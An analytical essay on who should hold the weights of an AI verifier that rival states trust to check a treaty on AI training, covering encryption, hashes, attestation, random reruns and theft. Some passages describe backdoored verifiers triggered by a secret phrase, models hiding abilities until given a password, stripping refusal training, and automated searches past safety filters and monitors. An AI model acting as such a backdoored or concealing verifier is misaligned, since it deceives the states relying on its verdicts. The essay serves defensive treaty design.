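# Custody arrangements for the weights of an AI model trusted by rival states

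## What a shared verifier is and what its custodian must prevent

A shared verifier is an AI model that rival states trust to check whether each of them is keeping an agreement. The model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and whoever has that file can run, copy and alter the model. The rivals therefore have to agree on who keeps the file and how. One of them could keep it for both, or each could hold an identical copy. They could also deposit it with a neutral country, encrypt it with a key split among several parties, divide the computation among machines controlled by different parties, or use processors designed to prevent their owners from reading the data being processed. As far as is publicly known, no states use such a verifier yet, so none has had to choose among these arrangements.

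Suppose that states A and B have agreed not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Each keeps logs of what its data centres do. The logs would show whether a state has kept the rule, but they also describe commercial secrets and military projects, so neither state will let the other's inspectors read them. Instead, the two governments agree on one model to check whether the logs contain a training run above the limit, and they allow it to answer only "kept" or "broken". Both sets of logs go into a sealed computer, the model reads them and prints one word for each state, and the operators wipe the machine's memory. Each state learns whether the other kept the rule and, if everything worked, nothing else about the other's data centres.

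Much of a shared verifier's appeal is that it can be wiped. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that an operator can verifiably erase a computer's memory but not a human inspector's. It adds that the state doing the checking has somewhat less reason to trust an automated test than a person who is free to follow up anything odd. A and B would also be departing from usual practice, since states have so far mostly sent people. AMC Insights (2026) found that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties themselves 95 per cent of the time.

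### Proposals and prototypes

The version of the idea closest to arms control comes from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that two countries would design together and then use to evaluate each other's models inside a data centre both trust. Designing it jointly gives each side grounds to believe that the bot is competent and has no backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. The researchers rated AI work of this general kind as moderately feasible and one to four years away. They also warned that a model capable enough to do the job may not be trustworthy enough to be given it.

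In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025) argued more generally that a capable model could serve as a trusted third party, an honest go-between for people who want to compute a joint result from secret data. Cryptographic methods already let people do this without a go-between, but the parties must first specify the computation exactly, and larger computations take more resources. It is hard to write a formula for deciding whether a set of logs contains a violation. With a trusted model, the parties would agree on the model, its prompt (the written instructions it receives) and the inputs and outputs to allow. In one example, a regulator and a company fix a question about whether the company stores private data safely, and the model may answer only YES or NO.

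One objection is that this swaps one trusted third party for another. Shumailov and colleagues accept that description but reply that the trust is of a different kind, because the parties rely on a model that keeps no memory and has no channel to the outside, rather than on somebody's honesty. The difference is real, but it holds only while the machine works that way, and someone has to run it. They say that no established standard exists for who that should be and suggest a neutral host as one approach. At the time, they judged the properties their scheme needs to be "only partially achievable".

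The first working system appeared in September 2026. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models of seven to nine billion parameters inside protected hardware to answer questions about a private document, find what several private collections have in common, and search a private database. Even inside protected hardware, a model can reveal secrets in its answers. On the document task, questions crafted to extract protected details succeeded every time against two of the three models without further safeguards and 59 per cent of the time against the third. Extra training, plus a second model that screened the answers, reduced the rate to 3 per cent or less. These figures count only details that an automatic detector had already marked as sensitive, mostly names, places and dates. A chip design or a troop deployment would be harder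 to mark. The prototype also assumes that the hardware manufacturer is honest, which a rival state might not accept.

None of this amounts to a treaty verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring "the possibilities and limits" of cooperation between the two countries most likely to need it, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

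### Weights, keys, hashes and signatures

To process a sentence, a language model's program turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and turns the result back into words. The program is fairly short, and what the model learned in training is stored in the weights. The running example here is a verifier with one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in one byte, which makes a one-terabyte file. This size is realistic, since Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, takes up a little over 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Either file fits on a portable drive small enough for a shirt pocket.

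Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The simplest kind uses the same key to lock and unlock the file, usually 256 random bits, or 32 bytes. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys of that length, far too many for anyone to try. The encrypted verifier still fills a terabyte, but its key fits on one line of paper as 64 characters. Another kind uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it.

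A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. One common method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, and changing one of the verifier's eight trillion bits produces a completely different hash. Some different files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for a sound method. Before the verifier goes into custody, technicians from A and B can compute its hash together on a machine both have inspected, and each government can take a copy of the hash home. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it lets either side check years later whether a file presented as the verifier is the one they approved.

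A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this signer signed this exact message. Software companies sign their updates this way. A and B could both sign the hash of the approved verifier, and the computer that runs it could refuse any file without both signatures.

The two tools also help with the evidence. Under the scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network record what a state's computers are doing. The state being checked keeps the records, and the other side receives only signed hashes of them. When challenged, the state must feed a random selection of the records into a secure machine, which releases an answer in a format agreed beforehand. If the state had altered those records in the meantime, they would no longer match the hashes.

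A matching hash identifies a file, but B also wants to know what the computer in front of it is actually running. Duddu and He address this by having the processor hash the weights it has loaded and sign the result, a procedure called attestation. Its reliability depends on the hardware. Hashing took about a minute for their small models. At that rate, a trillion weights would take a couple of hours each time the operators load the model.

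### Theft, unilateral modification and denial of access

*Theft* means obtaining a usable copy of the weights without authority. An encrypted copy is not usable until the thief also obtains the key. The thief may be an outsider, the custodian, or a party to the agreement. Suppose that a technician at the data centre copies the decrypted file to a portable drive and sells it to A's intelligence service. The original stays in place with the same hash and the verifier still gives correct answers, so B may never find out. A can now test its evidence on a private copy before submitting it.

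*Unilateral modification* means changing or replacing the verifier without the other side's consent. For example, B might host the machine and train the model a little more so that it answers "kept" whenever a certain odd phrase appears in the logs. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, since nobody else knows the phrase. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar trick, a model that hides its abilities until it receives a password, and are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would catch it. A also can't count on the model's own training to resist such tampering. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, from March 2026, states that no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round a model's rules of behaviour.

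The definition of a unilateral change covers more than edits to the weights. It includes restoring an older version that only one side wants. It also includes rewriting the prompt or the filter that limits the answers, since either can change how the verifier behaves, and a hash of the weights alone would not detect it. An update that both states approve is not unilateral, however large it is. The custodian cannot protect against a backdoor that one side inserted while the two were building the model together, because good custody preserves exactly what the parties approved, including any hidden flaws.

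*Denial of access* means that one side, or the custodian, prevents another side from using the verifier. For example, if the machine is on A's territory and B asks for a check after seeing signs of a forbidden training run, A might close the building for six weeks of electrical repairs. Deleting the only copy of the weights or withholding the key would also be denial. Unlike theft, denial is obvious to B at once, although B may find it hard to prove that the repairs were unnecessary. If A keeps the building open but refuses to hand over the logs the verifier needs to read, A has breached the agreement, but custody has not failed, because the verifier is still available.

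### Possessing, running and changing

Custody of a model involves three separate powers, though people speak of "having" a model as if it were one. An agreement can give each power to a different party. Possessing the weights means holding them in readable form. Running the model means asking it questions and getting answers. Changing the verifier means deciding which weights and instructions count as the official ones.

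People can run a model without possessing its weights, as millions do every day with commercial AI models. Possessing the weights lets a state run the model anywhere and alter its own copy, but does not by itself let it change the shared verifier. If A steals the weights and retrains them, B will still accept answers only from the version whose hash both governments signed. To change the verifier, A must also get its altered version onto the official machine and past the hash check.

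A and B might give possession of the weights to a neutral state, N1, let each government request runs of the model, and allow changes only when both have signed. Theft then means that someone other than N1 has obtained the weights, or that N1 has used them in ways the terms don't allow. Modification means that someone has changed the weights without both signatures, and denial means that A or B can no longer get the model run.

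The power to run the verifier also needs limits. A single answer of "kept" or "broken" carries at most one bit of information, but a thousand answers to different questions can carry a thousand bits, and a state that chooses its questions well could piece together a good part of what the other side's logs contain. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that asks whether a rival's military AI recognises a particular camouflage pattern, where a one-word answer exposes a weakness. A state that could run the verifier in private as often as it liked could also feed it invented logs until it found a set that passed. Such access would give the state much of what it could gain by stealing the weights.

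### At rest and in use

Weights are at rest when they are in storage and the model isn't running. Encrypting them means the custodian mainly has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte file. Once A and B have agreed on the hash, their technicians generate a random key, encrypt the file and destroy every readable copy. The encrypted file then needs little guarding, because nobody can use it without the key. A, B and N1 can each keep a copy, and so could a dozen other countries. The parties can lock the key in a safe or divide it among several holders.

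Encrypting the weights has drawbacks. The key is easier to copy unnoticed than the weights are, because it fits in a text message or a photograph of a sheet of paper. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and an alert operator might notice. Losing the key is also as bad as losing every copy of the weights, because nobody can decrypt the file without it. Encryption alone doesn't prevent a swap either, since a custodian with the key could encrypt a different model and put it in the vault. The parties still have to check the hash after decryption.

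The protection ends when someone loads the model to run it. Processors multiply by the actual weights, and multiplying by the scrambled ones gives meaningless results. Some cryptographic methods avoid unscrambling the weights, but they are enormously slower. In practice, then, the verifier's weights must be readable in the chips' memory whenever it runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen of them, with cables between them and an operator who can log in. Whoever controls those machines can try to copy what is in memory without ever learning the key. Shumailov and colleagues noted that the protected modes of the H100 and its successor, the H200, did not keep data in the chip's own memory confidential, so operators had to isolate the machines by other means.

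How much this matters depends on how often the states use the verifier. If they use it for one week a year, the weights are exposed for about 2 per cent of the time, and inspectors from both sides could perhaps stay in the room throughout. If the verifier monitors data centres around the clock, its working weights are always exposed, and the key in the safe protects only the spare copies. Even one week of exposure is a risk, because a thief who copies the readable weights once no longer needs the key.

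## Why the weights would be worth stealing

Theft would matter much less if the verifier were useful only for reading treaty evidence. The argument that it would be useful for far more has three premises:

1. Catching a skilled, well-concealed violation takes a model near the frontier, meaning one about as capable as the best that exist at the time.
2. Ability of that kind is general, so the same model could also do research, break into computers or help to design weapons.
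3. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to drop any restrictions on its use.

If all of this is right, a good verifier is worth stealing, and each improvement would give somebody a stronger reason to steal it, which would be awkward for A and B. There is little doubt that a thief could remove the restrictions, or that today's leading models have general abilities. It is much less clear whether the job needs a model with general abilities. That depends on what the verifier must do under the agreement.

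### Could a weaker model do the job?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once somebody has written it in a formal language, a small program can check every line. If checking a treaty were like this, A and B could use a modest model, and its weights would hardly be worth stealing.

Some of the work takes almost no intelligence. Suppose the agreement makes each state account for every hour its AI chips run. State A must say what each job was, and a secure machine reruns a random sample of the jobs to see whether the results match A's records. Checking the account means adding up hours and comparing results. The hard part, producing a complete and consistent account, falls on A, which knows what its computers did.

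Verification is harder when the violation is hidden, because the verifier has to find it, whereas a proof checker is given the proof. Suppose A has broken a forbidden training run into hundreds of pieces and labelled them as weather forecasts. If an informer pointed to the pieces, a fairly weak model could probably confirm that they belonged together. Without the informer, the verifier must find the pattern among perhaps a million ordinary jobs, and it can answer "kept" only if it concludes that no such pattern exists. A can also use its own best models to plan the disguise.

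No one has tested a weak verifier against a state, but AI companies already use weaker models to watch stronger ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a report by the American developer of the Claude models, describes two monitors that review the company's internal AI traffic. One of them was Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had good reason to want strong monitoring and by then had the considerably more capable Mythos 5. However, a tester from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

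A strong AI opponent makes a treaty verifier's job harder. The October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system that searches for ways past the filters that stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with outside people who had looked for the same weaknesses in return for rewards. It matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days where the people had taken weeks or months. A treaty verifier does a different job from those filters, but a state hiding a training run could use the same kind of search to find ways past it.

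A near-frontier model seems necessary if the agreement depends on finding hidden activity or on judging how dangerous a rival's newest model is, the job Scher and Thiergart intended for their Evaluations Bot. An agreement that depends on full accounts and random reruns could probably use a weaker model. Negotiators could make the weights less worth stealing by writing rules that a weaker model could check, though they might then have to give up restrictions that only a more capable one could verify.

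### General ability and removable restrictions

The same leading models can do both ordinary and harmful work. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described people misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for hacking, surveillance and weapons work. Other customers use these general-purpose models for office work and programming. That month, the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, reported that the models were making steady progress on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. Anthropic added that open models were behind but often still capable enough to cause concern.

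OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, but government testers have also found strong hacking abilities in them.

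A and B could try to make the weights less useful to a thief by building a verifier that knows about data centres and little else, but for an agreement about AI the benefit would be limited. A model that can recognise a disguised training run has to understand how engineers organise training runs, and that knowledge would also help somebody plan a forbidden one. A verifier for a chemical weapons agreement would raise the same problem with chemistry. Specialised models are also usually general models trained a little further, and they are likely to keep much of their general ability.

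Many of the restrictions on a model come from separate software rather than from its weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 for approved users, but the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 just has more filters around it. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5. The same applies to a verifier whose surrounding program lets it answer only "kept" or "broken", because a thief could run the weights without that program.

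Developers can also train a model itself to refuse harmful requests, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. When AISI tested published models, one occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past most of these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

According to RAND (2024), an American research institute, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to use them: enough computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Any state likely to attempt the theft could obtain the dozen or so processors that the verifier needs.

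### How much the thief already has

A thief gains from the verifier's general abilities only to the extent that they exceed what it could get anyway. If A's own laboratories have a better model, A gains little research or hacking ability from taking the verifier. B may gain a great deal if its laboratories are a year behind, and so may a third country or a criminal group. The state that is ahead therefore has more to lose from putting its best model into shared custody, even if its export laws allow it.

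Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so these models set the minimum capability available to everyone. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated computer networks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from the previous November. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

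AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also could not tell whether open models would soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Within weeks, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) partly answered that question by testing Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in web browsers, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

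The two institutes did not convert these results into months, but other evidence suggests a lag of about half a year or more. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios early in 2026, and Kimi K3, released that July, has now reached the same point. In November, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

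If a similar lag applied to verification, the stolen weights would soon lose most of their value. If A and B adapted the best closed model of January and locked it away, anyone could download a model of similar ability by August. The thief would also lack the know-how to build the model's successor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such know-how is spread through code, documents and people's heads, whereas weights can be stolen as a single file. But would-be violators may get better models every few months. The verifier would then need upgrades to keep up with them, and each upgrade would make it worth stealing again.

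### Building the verifier on published weights

A and B could avoid much of the problem by starting with an open-weight model. RAND's researchers saw no value in guarding copies of a model once its developer has made it public, because anyone can download it. AISI adds that a provider cannot alter or withdraw weights that users already hold. B could keep its own copy and would not depend on A or on a company for the model. It would still depend on A for the logs and for access to any sealed machine that reads them.

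Any party that holds the weights can study the verifier in private for cases it misjudges, and publishing them would give everyone that opportunity. SecurityWeek made a similar point in 2024, observing that criminals could use the stolen weights of a fraud detector to learn how to evade it. An open model would also be some months behind the models that a violator might use to hide its activities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggested that open models can look strong on the surface yet sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. That would be a serious weakness in a verifier, since a cheating state will try to produce evidence unlike anything the model has seen.

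The strongest open models in the 2026 tests were Chinese, so Chinese companies would have built the verifier for an agreement between the United States and China. The American side could examine every weight and still miss a backdoor.

The parties could instead train a new verifier together and publish its weights. If the verifier were near the frontier, this would remove the reason to steal it, but only by giving everyone its capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, called open models "a public good" provided that they lack dangerous capabilities, and a verifier capable enough to need guarding would probably not meet that condition. Publishing the weights therefore suits agreements that a modest model can check, but is much less help where the verifier has to detect cheating by a state using the latest models.

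### Theft and distillation

A state that wants a rival's AI abilities can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs, instead of stealing weights. It collects the outputs by asking the stronger model a very large number of questions, often through ordinary customer accounts.

In September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believed that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop quoted them calling distillation "the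 core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to Just Security, Anthropic had said in February that three of the six had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

When the White House made a similar accusation in April, before the September advisory, the Chinese Embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

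Weights would be worth stealing even if distillation works well, because a distilled copy appears to be worse than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. The Decoder saw support for the accusations in Kimi K3's hacking results, which were well below those of the American models. This is weak evidence, since a developer with less computing power could fall short without distilling anything. A thief with the actual weights would get all of the original's abilities at once, without having to train a model to imitate them.

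A treaty verifier would also be a very poor target for distillation. Even 16 million answers of "kept" or "broken" would contain at most two megabytes of information, compared with a terabyte of weights. A distiller wants long answers that show how the model worked through a problem. Anthropic has begun to shorten and paraphrase some of that text before customers see it, though it describes this defence as "not yet highly robust". According to the blogger's account of the risk report, closing off such routes makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A verifier that gives one-word answers closes off distillation almost completely, so a state that wanted to get the verifier's abilities from the verifier itself would have to take the weights.

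### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's 2024 study gave companies and governments a common scale for the security of weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from unpatched software and bribery to a military takeover of the building. They defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop | Independent layers of defence |
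|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | None specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The verifier should be protected at level 5, because the parties to the agreement may be the states with the best hackers, and a rival's frontier model could well be a top priority for them to steal. In 2024 RAND judged that level of protection "currently not possible". Some of its experts thought no system would ever seriously hinder the most determined states, while others thought level 3 measures would be enough against anybody.

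More than two years later, the leading laboratories were still around level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at level 3 or just below it. Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. According to the blogger's reading of its risk report, the company designs its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using previously unknown software flaws, and it believes no other frontier developer can either.

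Work to improve on this is under way. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. That May, Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible for its work within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, without matching physical security, to measure how much such isolation would slow its staff. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

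A treaty verifier should be easier to isolate than a commercial model. RAND assumed that laboratories must keep their models online for customers, and many employees need to work with them. The verifier could be kept in one guarded room with no network connection, answer a few hundred questions a year and have a staff of a dozen. Strict isolation is unattractive to companies in large part because it lowers productivity, which would hardly matter for the verifier.

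However, if A and B adapt a commercial model, its developer keeps the original weights, and a thief interested in research or hacking can attack that copy instead of the vault. RAND warned that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection, and every further copy of the verifier would add another target. If the developer were at level 3, even a perfect vault would protect little more than the changes A and B had made for the treaty. If they trained the verifier from scratch, the vault would protect the whole model.

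## Custody by one of the rivals

In the simplest arrangement, state A stores the only official copy of the verifier and runs it in one of its data centres. A feeds in its logs, B sends its logs from abroad, and B receives the verdicts on both sets. Companies already sell AI this way.

Custody by one rival is also the cheapest arrangement. The two governments don't have to pay a neutral host, build a second data centre or work out how to share a key. If one of A's laboratories built the model, that laboratory already has the machines, the staff and the original weights. The two governments would probably adopt this arrangement by default unless B objected strongly enough to help pay for a better one.

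From the start, A could read B's logs in the memory of its own machines, so B would have to either trust A not to look or send only evidence it could safely reveal.

### What sole custody allows A to do

Sole custody protects fairly well against theft by outsiders, who have only one site to attack. If the model came from A's own laboratory, A also has a strong reason to guard it. B sees only one-word answers, so it can steal little from a distance. But A has the whole model and can use it for its own research and test forged logs on it in private. If the two states built the verifier together, A also keeps everything B contributed.

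A could substitute another model without touching the approved file. The file could stay in the vault with the correct hash while A sends the logs to a slightly retrained copy. A could even run the approved model on ordinary cases and use the altered copy only for logs that show a forbidden training run.

Refusing service is even easier. A can run the verifier on its own logs before B asks for a verdict, and if the answer is "broken", it can claim a cooling failure. The treaty could count an unexplained refusal as a breach, but cooling systems do fail, and B would have to decide each time whether to accuse A. Better checks against substitution would not prevent such refusals and might make them more likely, because a state that can't safely falsify a verdict has more reason to withhold it.

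### Checking from outside which model answered

Customers of commercial AI services face a milder version of B's problem. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of such services. Only seven dealt with service integrity, which mostly means whether customers get the model they were promised and are billed as agreed. Ten of the defences it covers use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from the provider, and all ten require the provider's cooperation. The table shows what each of B's options would prove and what B would need for it.

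| Check | What a clean result shows | What B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash agreed in advance | The stored file is the approved one | A's permission to hash the file |
| Statistical test of answers | The tested answers look like the approved model's | A copy of the weights for comparison, but no help from A during the test |
| Re-running a random sample | False verdicts are rare | A's records of each run, and a second machine with the weights |
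| Cryptographic proof | This answer came from the approved weights | A's agreement to produce a proof with each answer |
| Resident inspectors | Operators loaded the approved file, and nobody was seen replacing it | A's permission to enter and stay |

Zhou and colleagues found that the statistical test is the only one of these a customer could run alone. It compares a service's answers with those from the genuine weights. In mid-2024, researchers used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match. This was possible because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, a customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but cannot show that the model was the right one to begin with.

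Newer tests can detect a provider that uses a substitute model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the answers that remain very surprising after an adjustment for the provider's settings. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test never caught it, even with 400 requests. A's substitute would probably resemble the approved model even more closely, since A would start from the approved weights and change as little as possible.

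These tests also have little to measure when the only answers are "kept" and "broken". *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-word answers, but it relies on variation in the answers to a harmless everyday question. A treaty verifier would not normally accept such a question, and its operators would probably set it to give the same answer every time. Comparing accuracy can also miss a substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found signs that one unofficial reseller was passing off a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The two scored 43 and 45 per cent on a hard science test, although the substitute did much worse at competition mathematics.

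More seriously, the tests are designed to catch a provider who wants to save money. A cheap substitute has trouble imitating the real model on every possible test question, but A has the real model and can afford to run it, so it can answer anything that looks like a test honestly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this benchmark evasion and lists it among the attacks an auditor should expect. B could hide invented cases among its own logs, much as Scher and Thiergart suggested that an auditor might send questions through an employee's account so that they look like any others. But B cares most about the verdicts on A's logs, and A knows which logs those are because it supplies them.

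### Re-running a random sample

Repeating some runs gives B much stronger evidence. For each verdict, A signs a record of the evidence, the settings and the answer. B then picks some records at random, and a second machine repeats those runs with the approved weights.

Comparing only the final answers would prove little, because a substitute model would also answer "kept" for most honest logs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, proposes comparing a hash of some of the numbers that the model computes just before its answer. Even small changes to the weights would normally alter those numbers. Cankaya found that repeats on Nvidia chips matched to the last bit, except for a few models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. This counters the usual objection that AI chips round numbers differently from run to run, so an honest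 repeat might not match. To get a match, the second machine needs the exact weights and a record of the chip type, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they handled at once. A and B could fix most of this in the treaty. Commercial services are harder to check this way because even an honest provider's set-up keeps changing, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found.

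Suppose that the verifier gives one verdict a day on each of 82 data centres, or about 30,000 a year, and that A falsifies 1 per cent of them. Each record that B picks has a 99 per cent chance of being honest. The chance that 300 random picks are all honest is therefore 0.99<sup>300</sup>, and B catches at least one false verdict with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95.

The total number of verdicts hardly matters, provided that it is much larger than the sample. B needs more checks to catch rarer lies. If A falsified one verdict in a thousand, B would have a 96 per cent chance of catching A with 3,200 checks, according to Cankaya's formula.

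But A may need to lie about only one verdict. If B rechecks 300 of the 30,000 verdicts at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of picking that one, and it would have to recheck 28,500 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe a similar weakness in checks on how a model was trained, where a cheat can confine the discrepancies to a few points that a random sample will probably miss.

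How much this matters depends on what A wants to hide. To hide a forbidden training run that occupied one data centre for 90 days, A would need about 90 false verdicts, and B's sample would include at least one of them about 60 per cent of the time. To hide that its newest model is too dangerous, A would need only one false verdict, which the sample would be much less likely to include. B could improve its chances by rechecking the largest data centres more often, or those where satellite images show unusual activity. If the verifier answers only a few hundred questions a year, B can ask for all the answers to be rechecked.

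But the second machine also needs the weights, so if B keeps it on its own territory, A no longer has sole custody. The machine could instead be kept in A's building under joint guard. B could also recompute parts of the work inside sealed hardware, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes for customers of commercial models.

A cryptographic proof would make the second machine unnecessary. A's computer would prove that the answer came from the agreed weights, and B could check the proof without seeing the weights. Zhou and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM can do this for models of up to 13 billion parameters, taking less than 15 minutes per proof. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a verifier with a trillion parameters could need about 19 hours per proof. That would be too slow for a commercial chatbot, but two governments might accept it for a few hundred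 verdicts a year. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to reduce the computation such proofs require. No such proof would reveal a backdoor in the agreed weights.

### Resident inspectors

B could also send inspectors to watch the operators load the file, hash it on a machine that both sides have examined, and check that the cable carrying the logs leads to the right computer. The inspectors could do this without taking any weights home.

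Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied how companies can let outsiders test a closed model without losing it. Their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rates the risk of theft as medium when evaluators can only ask the model questions and high when they can read the weights. Its suggested controls include computing environments that block exports, records of every session, and passwords that expire automatically. It also cites Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta sent the model to approved researchers in 2023.

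The framework covers independent evaluators, not governments, and some of its protections would be weak between rivals. For example, a contract that requires an evaluator to destroy its data is unlikely to deter an intelligence service. A would have to rely on the physical controls and would probably want to search B's inspectors as they leave.

The inspectors might also be fooled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judged the top two not yet feasible as of January 2026. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A would be harder to audit than a company because it would have a state's resources and control the building. It could also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002.

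### GPS and BeiDou

Satellite navigation shows how a state may respond when a rival controls a service it depends on. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and provides its civilian signal for free. For most of the 1990s, it deliberately made that signal less accurate, so that civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres while American military receivers were not. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000 but said the United States could still deny the signal to a particular region.

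China had approved its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. It launched the first two satellites in late 2000, a few months after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, and extended service worldwide in 2020. According to a retired Chinese officer, the turning point came in 1996, when missiles China fired near Taiwan went astray, perhaps because the United States had cut off the signal. That story is hard to confirm, and the programme had already been approved by then, so the possibility of losing the signal seems to have been enough reason for China to build its own system.

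The United States' sole custody of GPS has still served most people well. Billions have used it, including in China while BeiDou was being built, and the United States has never shut it off worldwide. But a rival would find it harder to accept sole custody of a verifier. Anyone with a receiver at a surveyed spot could measure the error in the GPS signal, whereas B has no independent way to know the right verdict on A's secret logs. A would also have more to gain from tampering with a verifier that judges its own conduct than the United States had from misleading a particular driver.

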